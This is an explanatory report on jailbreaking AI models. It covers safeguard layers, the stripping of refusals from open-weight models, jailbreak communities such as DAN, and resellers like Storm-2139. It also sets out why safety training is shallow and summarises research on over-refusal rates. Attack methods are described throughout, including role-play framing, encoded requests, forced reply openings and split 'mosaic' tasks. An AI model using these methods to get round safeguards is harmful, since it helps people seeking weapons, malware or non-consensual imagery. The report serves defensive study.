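# Jailbreaking and Misuse of Released AI Models: Why Restrictions Are Undone and What Harm Follows

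## What restrictions do released models carry, and what counts as undoing them?

Jailbreaking an AI model means prompting it to produce something its safeguards exist to prevent. Companies that release chat models and image generators restrict them from producing help with weapons, malicious software, sexual images of real people, and many other things that vary by company. *Safeguards* are the measures that enforce these restrictions, from the model's training to the rules about who may use it. People regularly get past them. Some reword a request until it works. Others download a model whose developer has published it and alter it so that it stops refusing. It is harder to determine how much harm follows, partly because "jailbreak" covers everything from getting a rude limerick to getting a working cyberattack.

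### From raw text to a model that refuses

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers make a chat model. They first collect text from across the internet, then clean and filter it. In pre-training, the model then works through billions or trillions of examples. With text, it mostly predicts what comes next, and after each error the training program adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more. The resulting *base model* can continue almost any passage, but it has not been trained to answer questions or refuse them.

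Post-training teaches a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further on a small, chosen set of data, in this case examples of good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the well-rated kinds more likely. *Refusal training* applies the same methods to harmful requests, using examples of refusals and ratings that reward refusing. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them ("adversarial training").

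Refusal training mostly leaves the model's knowledge in place. A model that declines to explain a poison has usually still learned the chemistry, which a jailbreak can draw out. Filtering the training data keeps the model from learning the material in the first place. OpenAI used both methods on two models that anyone may download, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pre-training text and later trained the models to refuse a wide range of requests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, cite early evidence that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as assisting in weapon development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

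### What a provider puts around the model

People usually interact with a model through a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Much of the protection against misuse comes from the system around the models.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these outer layers in unusual detail for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. The most important is the *safety classifier*, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it rates as harmful. When a classifier blocked a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, the user got a notice and the request went to a less capable model. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block some requests that were probably innocent, a buffer it calls the safety margin. A wider margin catches more harmful requests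 but also blocks more innocent ones, which annoys programmers.

Other layers work more slowly. Providers review past use for patterns of abuse and can close the accounts responsible. They also control who can use each model. Claude Mythos 5, which had the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists refusal training and phased access among the measures developers must consider.

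No layer is reliable by itself, so developers combine several, an approach usually called defence in depth. Bengio's group compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, stacked in the hope that no hole runs all the way through. How well the combined layers work varies enormously between providers.

Image generators have similar layers of restrictions. Developers can filter nudity out of the training pictures, train a finished model to no longer draw it, screen prompts and generated images, and mark the images so that others can identify them as AI-made.

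### Hosted models and open-weight models

All of this assumes that the provider still controls access to the model. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People often call these models "open source", but the term is loose because most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or training code.

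Most of the safeguards outside the model itself no longer apply once someone downloads the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard ones, which are identity checks on customers, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs, all depend on the developer controlling the interface between user and model. The paper has some credibility on this point because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself.

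| Layer | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Present if the developer filtered | Travels with the weights |
| Refusal training | Present | Travels with the weights, but the holder can alter it |
| Safety classifiers | The provider runs them | Absent unless whoever runs the model adds them |
| Monitoring and bans | The provider sees use and can stop it | The developer sees nothing |
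| Access rules | The provider chooses its users | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power |
| Later repairs | Reach every user at once | Reach only those who choose to install them |

Safety training and the filtering of training data both still protect a model after release. Tse and colleagues write at one point that only safety training does, which is a little too strong, since they also rank filtered training data among the most durable defences available. Unlike data filtering, refusal training can be undone, and how easily is a separate research question.

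The classifiers become optional. OpenAI tells businesses using its open-weight models that they may need extra safeguards to reproduce the protections built into its hosted products. A company that runs such a model as a public service may well add them, but someone who downloaded it to avoid such safeguards won't.

Publication is also permanent. A website that hosts models can remove one, which deters casual users, but copies remain on other sites and private machines. OpenAI says it cannot add protections to its own released model afterwards or revoke anyone's access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem for much the same reason. A provider that offers a model only as a hosted service can much more easily tighten or loosen its restrictions after launch. For example, after Fable 5's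 launch, Anthropic changed its biology classifier so that it blocked many fewer harmless requests.

### Three routes to misuse

Someone who wants a model's help with something harmful can jailbreak a hosted model, use an open-weight model that no longer refuses such requests, or ask for help that no safeguard blocks.

Someone trying to jailbreak a hosted model can do little more than send it prompts. The journalist Kumari (2026), in *Explained*, describes the common approaches: presenting the request as role-play, disguising its wording, or approaching the forbidden subject gradually over several exchanges. The provider may have a record of the conversation and be able to close the user's account, and a trick that works one month may fail the next.

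Altering an open-weight model takes more skill, but it only has to be done once. A capable person can fine-tune the model further or edit its weights directly to produce a *stripped model*, one that no longer refuses. Tse and colleagues stress that the eventual misuser can be someone else, because a skilled team can publish its stripped model for people without such skill to download. Many of those people still can't afford the hardware to run the very largest models. Hosted models can sometimes be altered too, since some providers let customers fine-tune them, which can override their refusals.

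Models give some help freely even though criminals could use it. Most knowledge useful to a criminal is also useful to other people, and a provider that blocked all of it would have little left to sell. In a companion post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says its classifiers should allow requests such as debugging, network administration and questions about historical software flaws, any of which could help someone break into computer systems.

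Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and giving them to the model in separate conversations is a common tactic that falls between jailbreaking and plain asking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this as a jailbreak, although the provider may be happy for the model to answer each piece on its own. It seems fair to count it as jailbreaking when the model would have refused the whole request and the user split it up to avoid that refusal.

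Different routes to misuse need different remedies. A better classifier makes a hosted model harder to jailbreak, but it doesn't affect a model running on someone's own machine with its restrictions removed. When a model gives the help without being jailbroken or modified, the provider can stop it only by changing what the model refuses, which also denies that help to people with honest uses.

*Prompt injection* differs from jailbreaking, though the two are often confused. A jailbreaker is a user trying to get around the provider's restrictions. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the user is typically the victim. OpenAI trained its open-weight models to rank instructions by source, with the provider's and the developer's first, then the user's, and text returned by tools last.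 A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), accordingly lists jailbreaks and prompt injections as separate attacks the model learned to resist. Others use the term more loosely. Bengio and colleagues define prompt injection as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards, which includes ordinary jailbreaks, so readers need to check what a statistic under either label covers before relying on it.

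### Success rate, breadth and uplift

The most common measure of a jailbreak is its *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests for which the attack gets an answer judged harmful. The rate depends on which requests the testers chose, who or what judged the answers, and how many tries the attacker had. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so a 50% success rate over ten attempts would mean a *p* of only about 7%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, but the success rate for one attempt can still be far lower than the rate for ten.

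A jailbreak's breadth matters as well as its success rate. A *narrow jailbreak* unlocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. The research nonprofit FAR.AI sets the threshold at more than three quarters of such requests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Anthropic gives no figure and defines a universal jailbreak as a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. An announcement that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore means something slightly different depending on who makes it. Anthropic also recognises a minor jailbreak, which reaches only the safety margin and yields material that was probably harmless to begin with. Breadth matters most when a harmful project has many steps, because a technique that unlocks only one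 of them leaves the attacker stuck at the next.

Neither measure captures whether the answer was useful. *Uplift* does, by comparing how far a model takes a person toward a harmful goal with how far other available means would. It depends partly on the quality of the answers. If a jailbroken model produces ten candidate attacks of which two work, and only an expert can tell which two, a novice gains little.

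The comparison also changes over time, as Anthropic illustrates with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker very large uplift. The same output today would give none, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. Applied to the release of a whole model, this kind of comparison gives *marginal risk*, the extra risk the release adds to what existing technology already makes possible.

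### Three tests for a claim of harm

Showing that jailbreaking or a stripped model led to harm requires separate evidence that the person who caused the harm used a model, that someone undid a restriction to get the model's help, and that this help changed the outcome.

In an invented case, a freight company dismisses its bookkeeper, and three weeks later someone gets into the payroll system and diverts a month's wages. Police find an AI chat program on the bookkeeper's laptop, and a newspaper reports that a jailbroken chatbot robbed the company.

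An installed program proves very little. Conversations about the payroll system from before the theft would settle the first test, and if he used a hosted model, the provider may have its own copy of them. If he ran a downloaded model, no provider would have records, so their absence would not clear him.

Suppose the conversations exist and contain two requests. He asked for a polite email telling the payroll office that he had lost his password, and the model wrote it without refusing. He also asked for a program to break through the login page. The model refused, then complied when he recast the request as research for a novel. The claim passes the second test only for the program, because he got it through a narrow jailbreak. If he had used a stripped model, it would not have refused, but the claim would still pass because someone had already removed the refusals.

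Now suppose the program never worked, and he got in because a former colleague believed the email and reset his password. The newspaper was right that he used a model and jailbroke it, but the jailbreak had nothing to do with the theft. If he had been writing to that office competently for nine years, the email didn't give him much uplift either. If he could barely write the office's language, the theft may have depended on the model's help with the email. AI would then have contributed to a crime, though stronger safeguards against jailbreaking would not have prevented it.

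The claim would pass all three tests only in a version of the case where the program worked, he couldn't code, and no public tool would have done the same job. The last test will usually be the hardest, because it depends on what he would have managed without the model, and his laptop holds no record of that.

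## Who gets around the restrictions, and why do they do it?

Most people who try to get around a chat model's restrictions don't seem to be planning a crime. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About a quarter of them (231 people), or roughly two thirds of those who remembered a refusal, had tried to get an answer the chatbot had refused to give. They did so for entertainment, out of curiosity about the chatbot's limits, or to get a particular piece of information, in about equal numbers. One person was writing a book with a gory scene, and another was sure the chatbot had misread a harmless request.

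The question was broad, so someone who once reworded a request counts the same as someone who spends every evening on jailbreaks. But anyone who wanted help with a crime had good reason not to admit it, even in an anonymous survey.

Conversation logs give a lower but less reliable figure. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, classed about 5% of 2.2 million logged conversations as jailbreak attempts. They counted a conversation as an attempt if software that detects toxic language scored the user's side above a threshold. This method counts users who swear at a chatbot and misses those who politely ask for a poison recipe inside a short story. The collection also includes logs from public events at the hacker conference DEF CON, where people were invited to break models. Providers could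 count attempts much more accurately because they hold the full records of their own services.

### The "Do Anything Now" years

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and people soon posted many screenshots on Twitter and Reddit showing ways around its refusals. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people that December and January, starting with those who posted most. Their jobs ranged from senior research scientist to taking inventory at a cannabis farm. They were mostly curious and enjoying themselves, and some also worried about what harm the models might do. The study defines the activity as non-malicious, but that partly reflects its participants, who had posted their attacks in public and agreed to a recorded video call.

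The best-known early jailbreak was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. In April 2023, Fortune (2023) described a small but growing jailbreaking community of anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and professors. One of them ran a website where visitors submitted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of what these people shared. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on prompt-sharing websites, in two public datasets and in invitation-based chat groups on Discord. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying mostly on the posters' own labels. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

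The team grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording and found 131 families. The first example of the earliest family, DAN, appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. The family stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it.

Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks belonged to amateurs, and 79% of the accounts posted only one. But 28 accounts kept posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most prolific shared 36 over about eight months. Some Discord users asked each other not to repost their prompts on public sites, to avoid detection. One family of related prompts reached Reddit 142 days after it appeared on Discord.

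Shen and colleagues also tested the prompts by combining five jailbreaks from each of the 11 largest families with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited. GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free ChatGPT, answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak and 69% on average with one. The best prompt worked almost every time. Many of these successes were fairly tame, since the forbidden subjects included financial advice and political lobbying as well as malware.

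These numbers are out of date, because after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. Even after the update, changing one word in ten raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 48% to 86%.

The use of personas and fictional scenarios has lasted much longer than the individual prompts. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses an organised contest in which participants still used them in 51% of their dialogues, more than any other approach.

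### Forums, contests and paid testers

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected their data. It had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Many of its users moved to Discord, where outsiders see less of what they do. Around the time of the ban, the social network X changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from January 2026.

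By then the forum was more than a place for hobbyists to show off. The Star (2025) relays a finding by WIRED magazine that users had been trading ways to make Google's Gemini undress women in photographs. One posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to replace her clothes with a bikini, and another user did so. Reddit removed the exchange after WIRED pointed it out. This is very different from tricking a chatbot into swearing, but the same people could learn to do both on the forum.

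Some people are also paid to jailbreak models. AI companies employ *red teams*, who attack a model so that its developer can fix it, and some companies pay bounties to outsiders who report jailbreaks privately. Other people jailbreak models in public contests, where what they do depends on the rules. In HackAPrompt, a global competition, the aim was nearly always to make the model print a specified phrase, so we can learn little from it about what people would do with a jailbreak outside a contest.

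Security companies look for jailbreaks partly because finding them is good publicity. In July 2026, Mindgard showed the news site Axios that a simple prompt already known to work on ChatGPT also made Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, produce sexual and violent images. The prompt never explicitly asked for such images, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

*Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, reports that some people keep new jailbreaks secret so they can use them before companies close the loopholes. Collections of public prompts therefore probably miss many of the jailbreaks that someone seriously intends to use.

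### When the refusal is a mistake

Some people jailbreak a model because it refused a reasonable request. Researchers measure these wrongful refusals with sets of harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program.

Current models now wrongly refuse very few of the requests in the older sets. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models in August 2026 and found that they wrongly refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the requests in one such set. On a newer and harder set, they wrongly refused between 15% and 45%. These ranges don't measure how often models wrongly refuse everyday requests, because the people who write the sets choose requests that are likely to confuse a model. The results on the harder set mainly show that models still judge a request partly by how it looks.

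Like refusal training, safety classifiers can keep harmless requests from being answered. Of all the requests labelled harmless in Jordan's collection and sent to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's safety classifier stopped about 9%, before or while the model was answering. Users can't get past these blocks by persuading the model, because the classifier stopped the request.

Models refuse harmless requests much more often in some specialist fields. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) had seen models flatly refuse routine requests in their own work on protein design. For *RefusalBench*, they wrote 47 harmless requests about human proteins and sent each one to 19 models five times. The models refused 20% of the time overall, but Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 91.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77%, while 13 of the 19 models refused 6% or less. Refusing more didn't always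 make a model safer. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as the version before it, yet both versions refused every request in the riskiest group.

A biologist whose request fails on one model can reword it until it works, though switching to another company's model may be easier. But three of the models that almost never refused the harmless requests also answered nearly all of the 15 requests that Weidener and colleagues wrote as ones a model should refuse. An overcautious provider can therefore drive honest customers to a model with hardly any safeguards, without any jailbreaking. Neither study tracked what users did next, so we don't know how often this happens.

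Companies sometimes leave a loophole open because closing it would also block legitimate users. The security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing the network's defences. According to The New York Times, the loophole was still open weeks after LayerX reported it to Anthropic. Closing it might stop some attackers, but it would also stop people whose job is to test networks.

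### The case for having no restrictions

Some people would object to a model's refusals even if it never refused a request by mistake. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular free tool that removes refusals from open-weight models, makes this case in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. He objects that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, which he says creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He sees AI as a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and says criminals use it as they use other tools. He also argues that if only the powerful can get unrestricted models, they will stay powerful permanently.

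Unlike a search engine, a chatbot also responds to its user's plans. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre that the US government supports, told NPR that he worries less about the information a model stripped of its restrictions gives than about the encouragement. He describes models responding with cheerful praise to a plan to build a bomb, and imagines the effect on someone who has nobody else to talk to.

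A more practical reply is that people with a good reason to use an unrestricted model could get one by proving who they are. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, accepts that such models have honest uses, including cybersecurity research. Anthropic already gives selected partners a version of its model with fewer safeguards. But this only partly answers Weidmann, because a company still chooses the partners, which tend to be large organisations.

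His argument seems strongest for subjects on which reasonable people disagree, such as politics, sex and violence in fiction. It is much weaker for explosives. Even if a few companies have too much say over political speech, it doesn't follow that a model should help someone build a bomb, and a tool that removes refusals removes them for both.

The people who want such models are a mixed group. NPR found several X users who said they had used stripped models to make pornography. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for Weidmann's tool. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. These are self-reports posted online, so they are decent evidence of what some extremists and criminals want from AI but much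 weaker evidence that they got it.

### Selling access

Criminals who can't jailbreak a model themselves can pay someone who can. Sellers have advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime, with no restrictions. The security company SlashNext concluded that most were only a front for jailbroken versions of public chatbots, with the notable exception of one called WormGPT. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-criminals “Jailbreak” AI Chatbots For Malicious Ends* reports that the arrangement also kept buyers anonymous. But the requests still go through the real provider's servers, so the provider can cut the service off if it notices.

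Some resellers use stolen accounts, which leaves the owner with the bill and probably the ban. The best-documented example is a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into creators, who wrote its software; providers, who adapted the software and supplied it to customers, often at several price levels; and users, who made images. Members collected login credentials that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed online. They used these to get into AI services, including the one through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, and resold the access with detailed instructions for getting past the safeguards. Much of what users made was sexual imagery, often of celebrities.

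Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. The court let the company seize a website central to the operation. Members of the group then speculated about who had been named and blamed one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used the service to generate "thousands of harmful images". These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but Microsoft was unusually well placed to know, since the images came from its own computers. Of the seven users of the network listed in the complaint, four allegedly made sexual images of celebrities without consent. The other three allegedly broke in through the same stolen accounts but, as far as Microsoft could tell, made nothing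 that broke its rules. They may just have wanted to use the model without paying.

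## Why does safety training leave ways around it?

Developers have been patching jailbreaks since ChatGPT's early months, and users have kept finding new ones, often of the same few kinds. This is partly because of how developers train models to refuse. But even with much better training, it would rarely be clear from a request who is asking or why, and someone who fails could usually try again.

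### Conflicting goals and uneven coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave two explanations that researchers still use. One is *competing objectives*. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a user can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. In the paper's mild example, GPT-4 refused to say which tools would cut down a stop sign, but answered when it was also told to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. Training rewards following that instruction because it is harmless in itself, and a refusal hardly ever follows enthusiastic agreement.

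The other explanation is *mismatched generalisation*: a model has abilities that its refusal training doesn't cover. It learns language from hugely varied text but learns to refuse from a much smaller and more ordinary set of examples. Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in plain English but answered it when the researchers wrote it in a standard computer encoding that turns text into a jumble of letters and digits. The model had probably learned the encoding from internet text, and its refusal training probably contained nothing so unusual.

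Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including a few controls, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 and Claude answered none. The best combination of tricks worked on 94% of the requests with GPT-4, and a slightly different one worked on 84% with Claude. For each request, at least one method worked on each model. The three best methods did about as well on 317 other requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the methods.

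They counted any reply on the forbidden subject as a success, whether or not it was correct, so these figures are a poor measure of uplift. They also couldn't see how the companies had trained the models, so their evidence for their explanations is indirect. The best evidence comes from small changes to the prompts. Replacing the enthusiastic opening with a plain "Hello!" cut the success rate on GPT-4 from 22% to 6%. That is a drop from only seven requests to two, but it is what competing objectives would predict.

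Fixing one kind of jailbreak didn't protect against the others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but some other method worked on each of the 32 requests. A more capable model could even be easier to jailbreak. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read encoded requests, so encoding worked on only 3% of them, compared with 34% for GPT-4. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

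The models in that test and many of the prompts are long out of date, but the two explanations have lasted better. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates both and reports that combining jailbreak techniques still takes models beyond what their safety training covers. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious, calling the explanations a prominent hypothesis and the causes of failure insufficiently understood. The explanations are a good guide to where to look for jailbreaks, but developers can't use them to work out how many remain.

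### Refusals that are only a few words deep

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on everything before it. The opening of a refusal therefore shapes what follows, much as "We regret to inform you" shapes the rest of a letter. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a problem they call *shallow safety alignment*.

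Researchers tested base versions of two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, which had no refusal training. Llama gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers started each of its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure dropped to 2%. The same opening reduced Gemma's rate from 85% to 1%. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to begin its replies with a refusal.

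To see whether real chat models had taken this shortcut, the team compared them with their base versions at each position in a harmful answer. They used a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

Here *p*(*v*) is the chat model's probability for the next token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the base model's, and the sum runs over every possible token. *D* is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

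Such a model can still do well in ordinary tests. The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. If training makes the first token of a harmful reply very unlikely, the whole reply becomes very unlikely, even if the later probabilities stay the same. But if someone supplies the opening, the first token's probability no longer matters. When the researchers wrote the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2's chat version went on to produce something harmful 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57% of the time.

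Anyone running an open-weight model can force its reply to begin this way, and in 2024 Anthropic also let customers write the start of Claude's replies. Ordinary chat users can only ask for a particular opening, as in the stop-sign example.

Safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example refusals don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then an apology. Training on human ratings doesn't help much either, because it scores replies that the model itself produces. Once those replies reliably begin with a refusal, the model almost never produces the later part of a harmful answer for training to correct.

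Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that safety training corrects the opening of a refusal much more than the rest, because tokens the model already considers likely produce only small corrections. The training error for a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. If a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.01, the error is 4.6 and training changes the model a lot. If it then gives a later token 0.98, the error is 0.02 and training changes the model very little. Their proof assumes that the later tokens become nearly certain. In the two Llama models they measured, probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off nearer 0.5, so the effect is present but weaker than in the proof.

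In a 2026 AAAI paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also trace the problem to weaker training signals later in a reply. They argue that early tokens influence everything after them, so training corrects them based on errors at many positions, while a late token mostly affects its own error. In a version of Llama 3.1, the divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 by the twentieth token.

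They then tested whether the undertrained part mattered. As the model wrote, they lowered the score of any token that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained one did. This cut the success rate of forced openings from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of ability. The suppressed tokens were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, which suggests that safety training shifts a model's whole manner of writing rather than blocking particular dangerous words.

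Developers can train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to keep the model useful. Bach and colleagues built their own correction into the training of four small models. The table gives the share of forced openings that led to harmful answers. The tests differed, so figures are comparable only within a row.

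| Model and study | Before deeper training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Qi and colleagues (40 tokens) | 57% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, Bach and colleagues | 23% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bach and colleagues | 90% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bach and colleagues | 86% | 44% |
| Qwen 3 8B, Bach and colleagues | 96% | 16% |

These are large improvements, but 44% is still high. The gains also shrink when the attack is less like the training. Against prompts that a computer had optimised by trial and error, Qi's deeper training only cut the success rate from 37% to 18%.

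The training method matters too. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses direct preference optimisation, a common method that shows a model a safe and a harmful answer and widens the gap between their probabilities. As the gap widens, the training signal weakens, so training can stall before the refusal is very likely. The paper's alternative keeps raising the probability of refusal, including when a response has already begun harmfully, and separately trains the model away from the harmful answer.

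More recent training methods affect later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and reports 2.7 times stronger suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models that reason before they answer. It finds that the training has a lasting effect throughout both the reasoning and the answer on harmful requests, but little effect on ordinary ones. Yet *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow. Its method has the model assess the request and commit to a decision before starting the reply.

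Depth isn't a complete cure, because a reply can turn harmful at any point. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage could redirect a model even after a long stretch of refusal. The model may still have the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens a model's turn partway through replies, then examined the model's internal activity at that point. This activity distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the replies grew longer, although the model didn't act on the difference.

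Nearly all the measurements in this research come from small open-weight models, often with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Outside researchers can't make the same comparisons on the largest hosted models, because they would also need access to the base versions.

### The words don't show who is asking

A shopkeeper choosing an alarm and a burglar planning a break-in might both ask, in exactly the same words, how long alarm companies usually take to respond. A model that receives only those words has to treat the two people alike, however good its training.

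The developer therefore has to decide for everyone who might send that request. If a share *q* of them mean harm, answering each of those does damage *H*, and answering each of the others does good *B*, refusing makes sense only when *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*B*. With one burglar for every 9,999 shopkeepers, the damage from helping the burglar would have to be more than 9,999 times the benefit to each shopkeeper. The ratio may well be that high for a question about making a pathogen spread more easily, but it almost certainly isn't for one about alarms. Much of cybersecurity falls in between, since defenders need to know how attacks work.

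Honest users often explain why they are asking, but others can easily lie about it. A model that ignores stated purposes will refuse many nurses, novelists and security testers, while one that believes them will help anyone who claims to have one of these jobs. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* treats phrases such as "for research" as a case of competing objectives, because they strengthen the pull toward being helpful. They do, but even a better-trained model couldn't check the claim from the text alone.

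Intent is even harder to see when the user splits up the task. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call this a *mosaic prompt* in *LLM Censorship*. A malicious program consists largely of functions with legitimate uses, such as encrypting files or sending them to another computer. A user can ask for each function in a separate conversation, without mentioning the program, and then combine them. A filter that judges one conversation at a time may be right to allow each request.

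The user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to fit them together, which limits how much a novice gains, though sometimes the model will supply that plan too. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that providers should treat misuse as a problem of computer security, where access controls and user monitoring are standard, and not expect a better filter to solve it. A provider that links one customer's requests over several weeks may notice a pattern that no single request reveals. Identity checks can also distinguish some legitimate users from malicious ones, but they reduce privacy and convenience.

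### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Several researchers have tried to prove that jailbreaks will always exist. Their results are much narrower than the claim that AI can never be safe, though people often summarise them that way.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a chat model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, where the bad part has a small weight α. Each sentence in the prompt that is more typical of the bad part shifts the balance toward it, much as each new clue shifts a detective's suspicions. If every such sentence multiplies the odds by about *e*^β, then *n* sentences raise them from roughly α to α*e*^(β*n*). However small α is, a long enough prompt makes that number large. They prove that the model will behave almost as badly as its bad part, to within a small margin ε, after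 a prompt of this many sentences:

(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

Because α appears inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour rarer helps little. A thousandfold reduction in α adds about 6.9 to the bracket. If β is 5, the low end of Wolf and colleagues' estimates for Llama models, the user needs only about 1.4 more sentences. In one of their experiments, a chat version of Llama 2 began to lose its agreeable manner after about three sentences.

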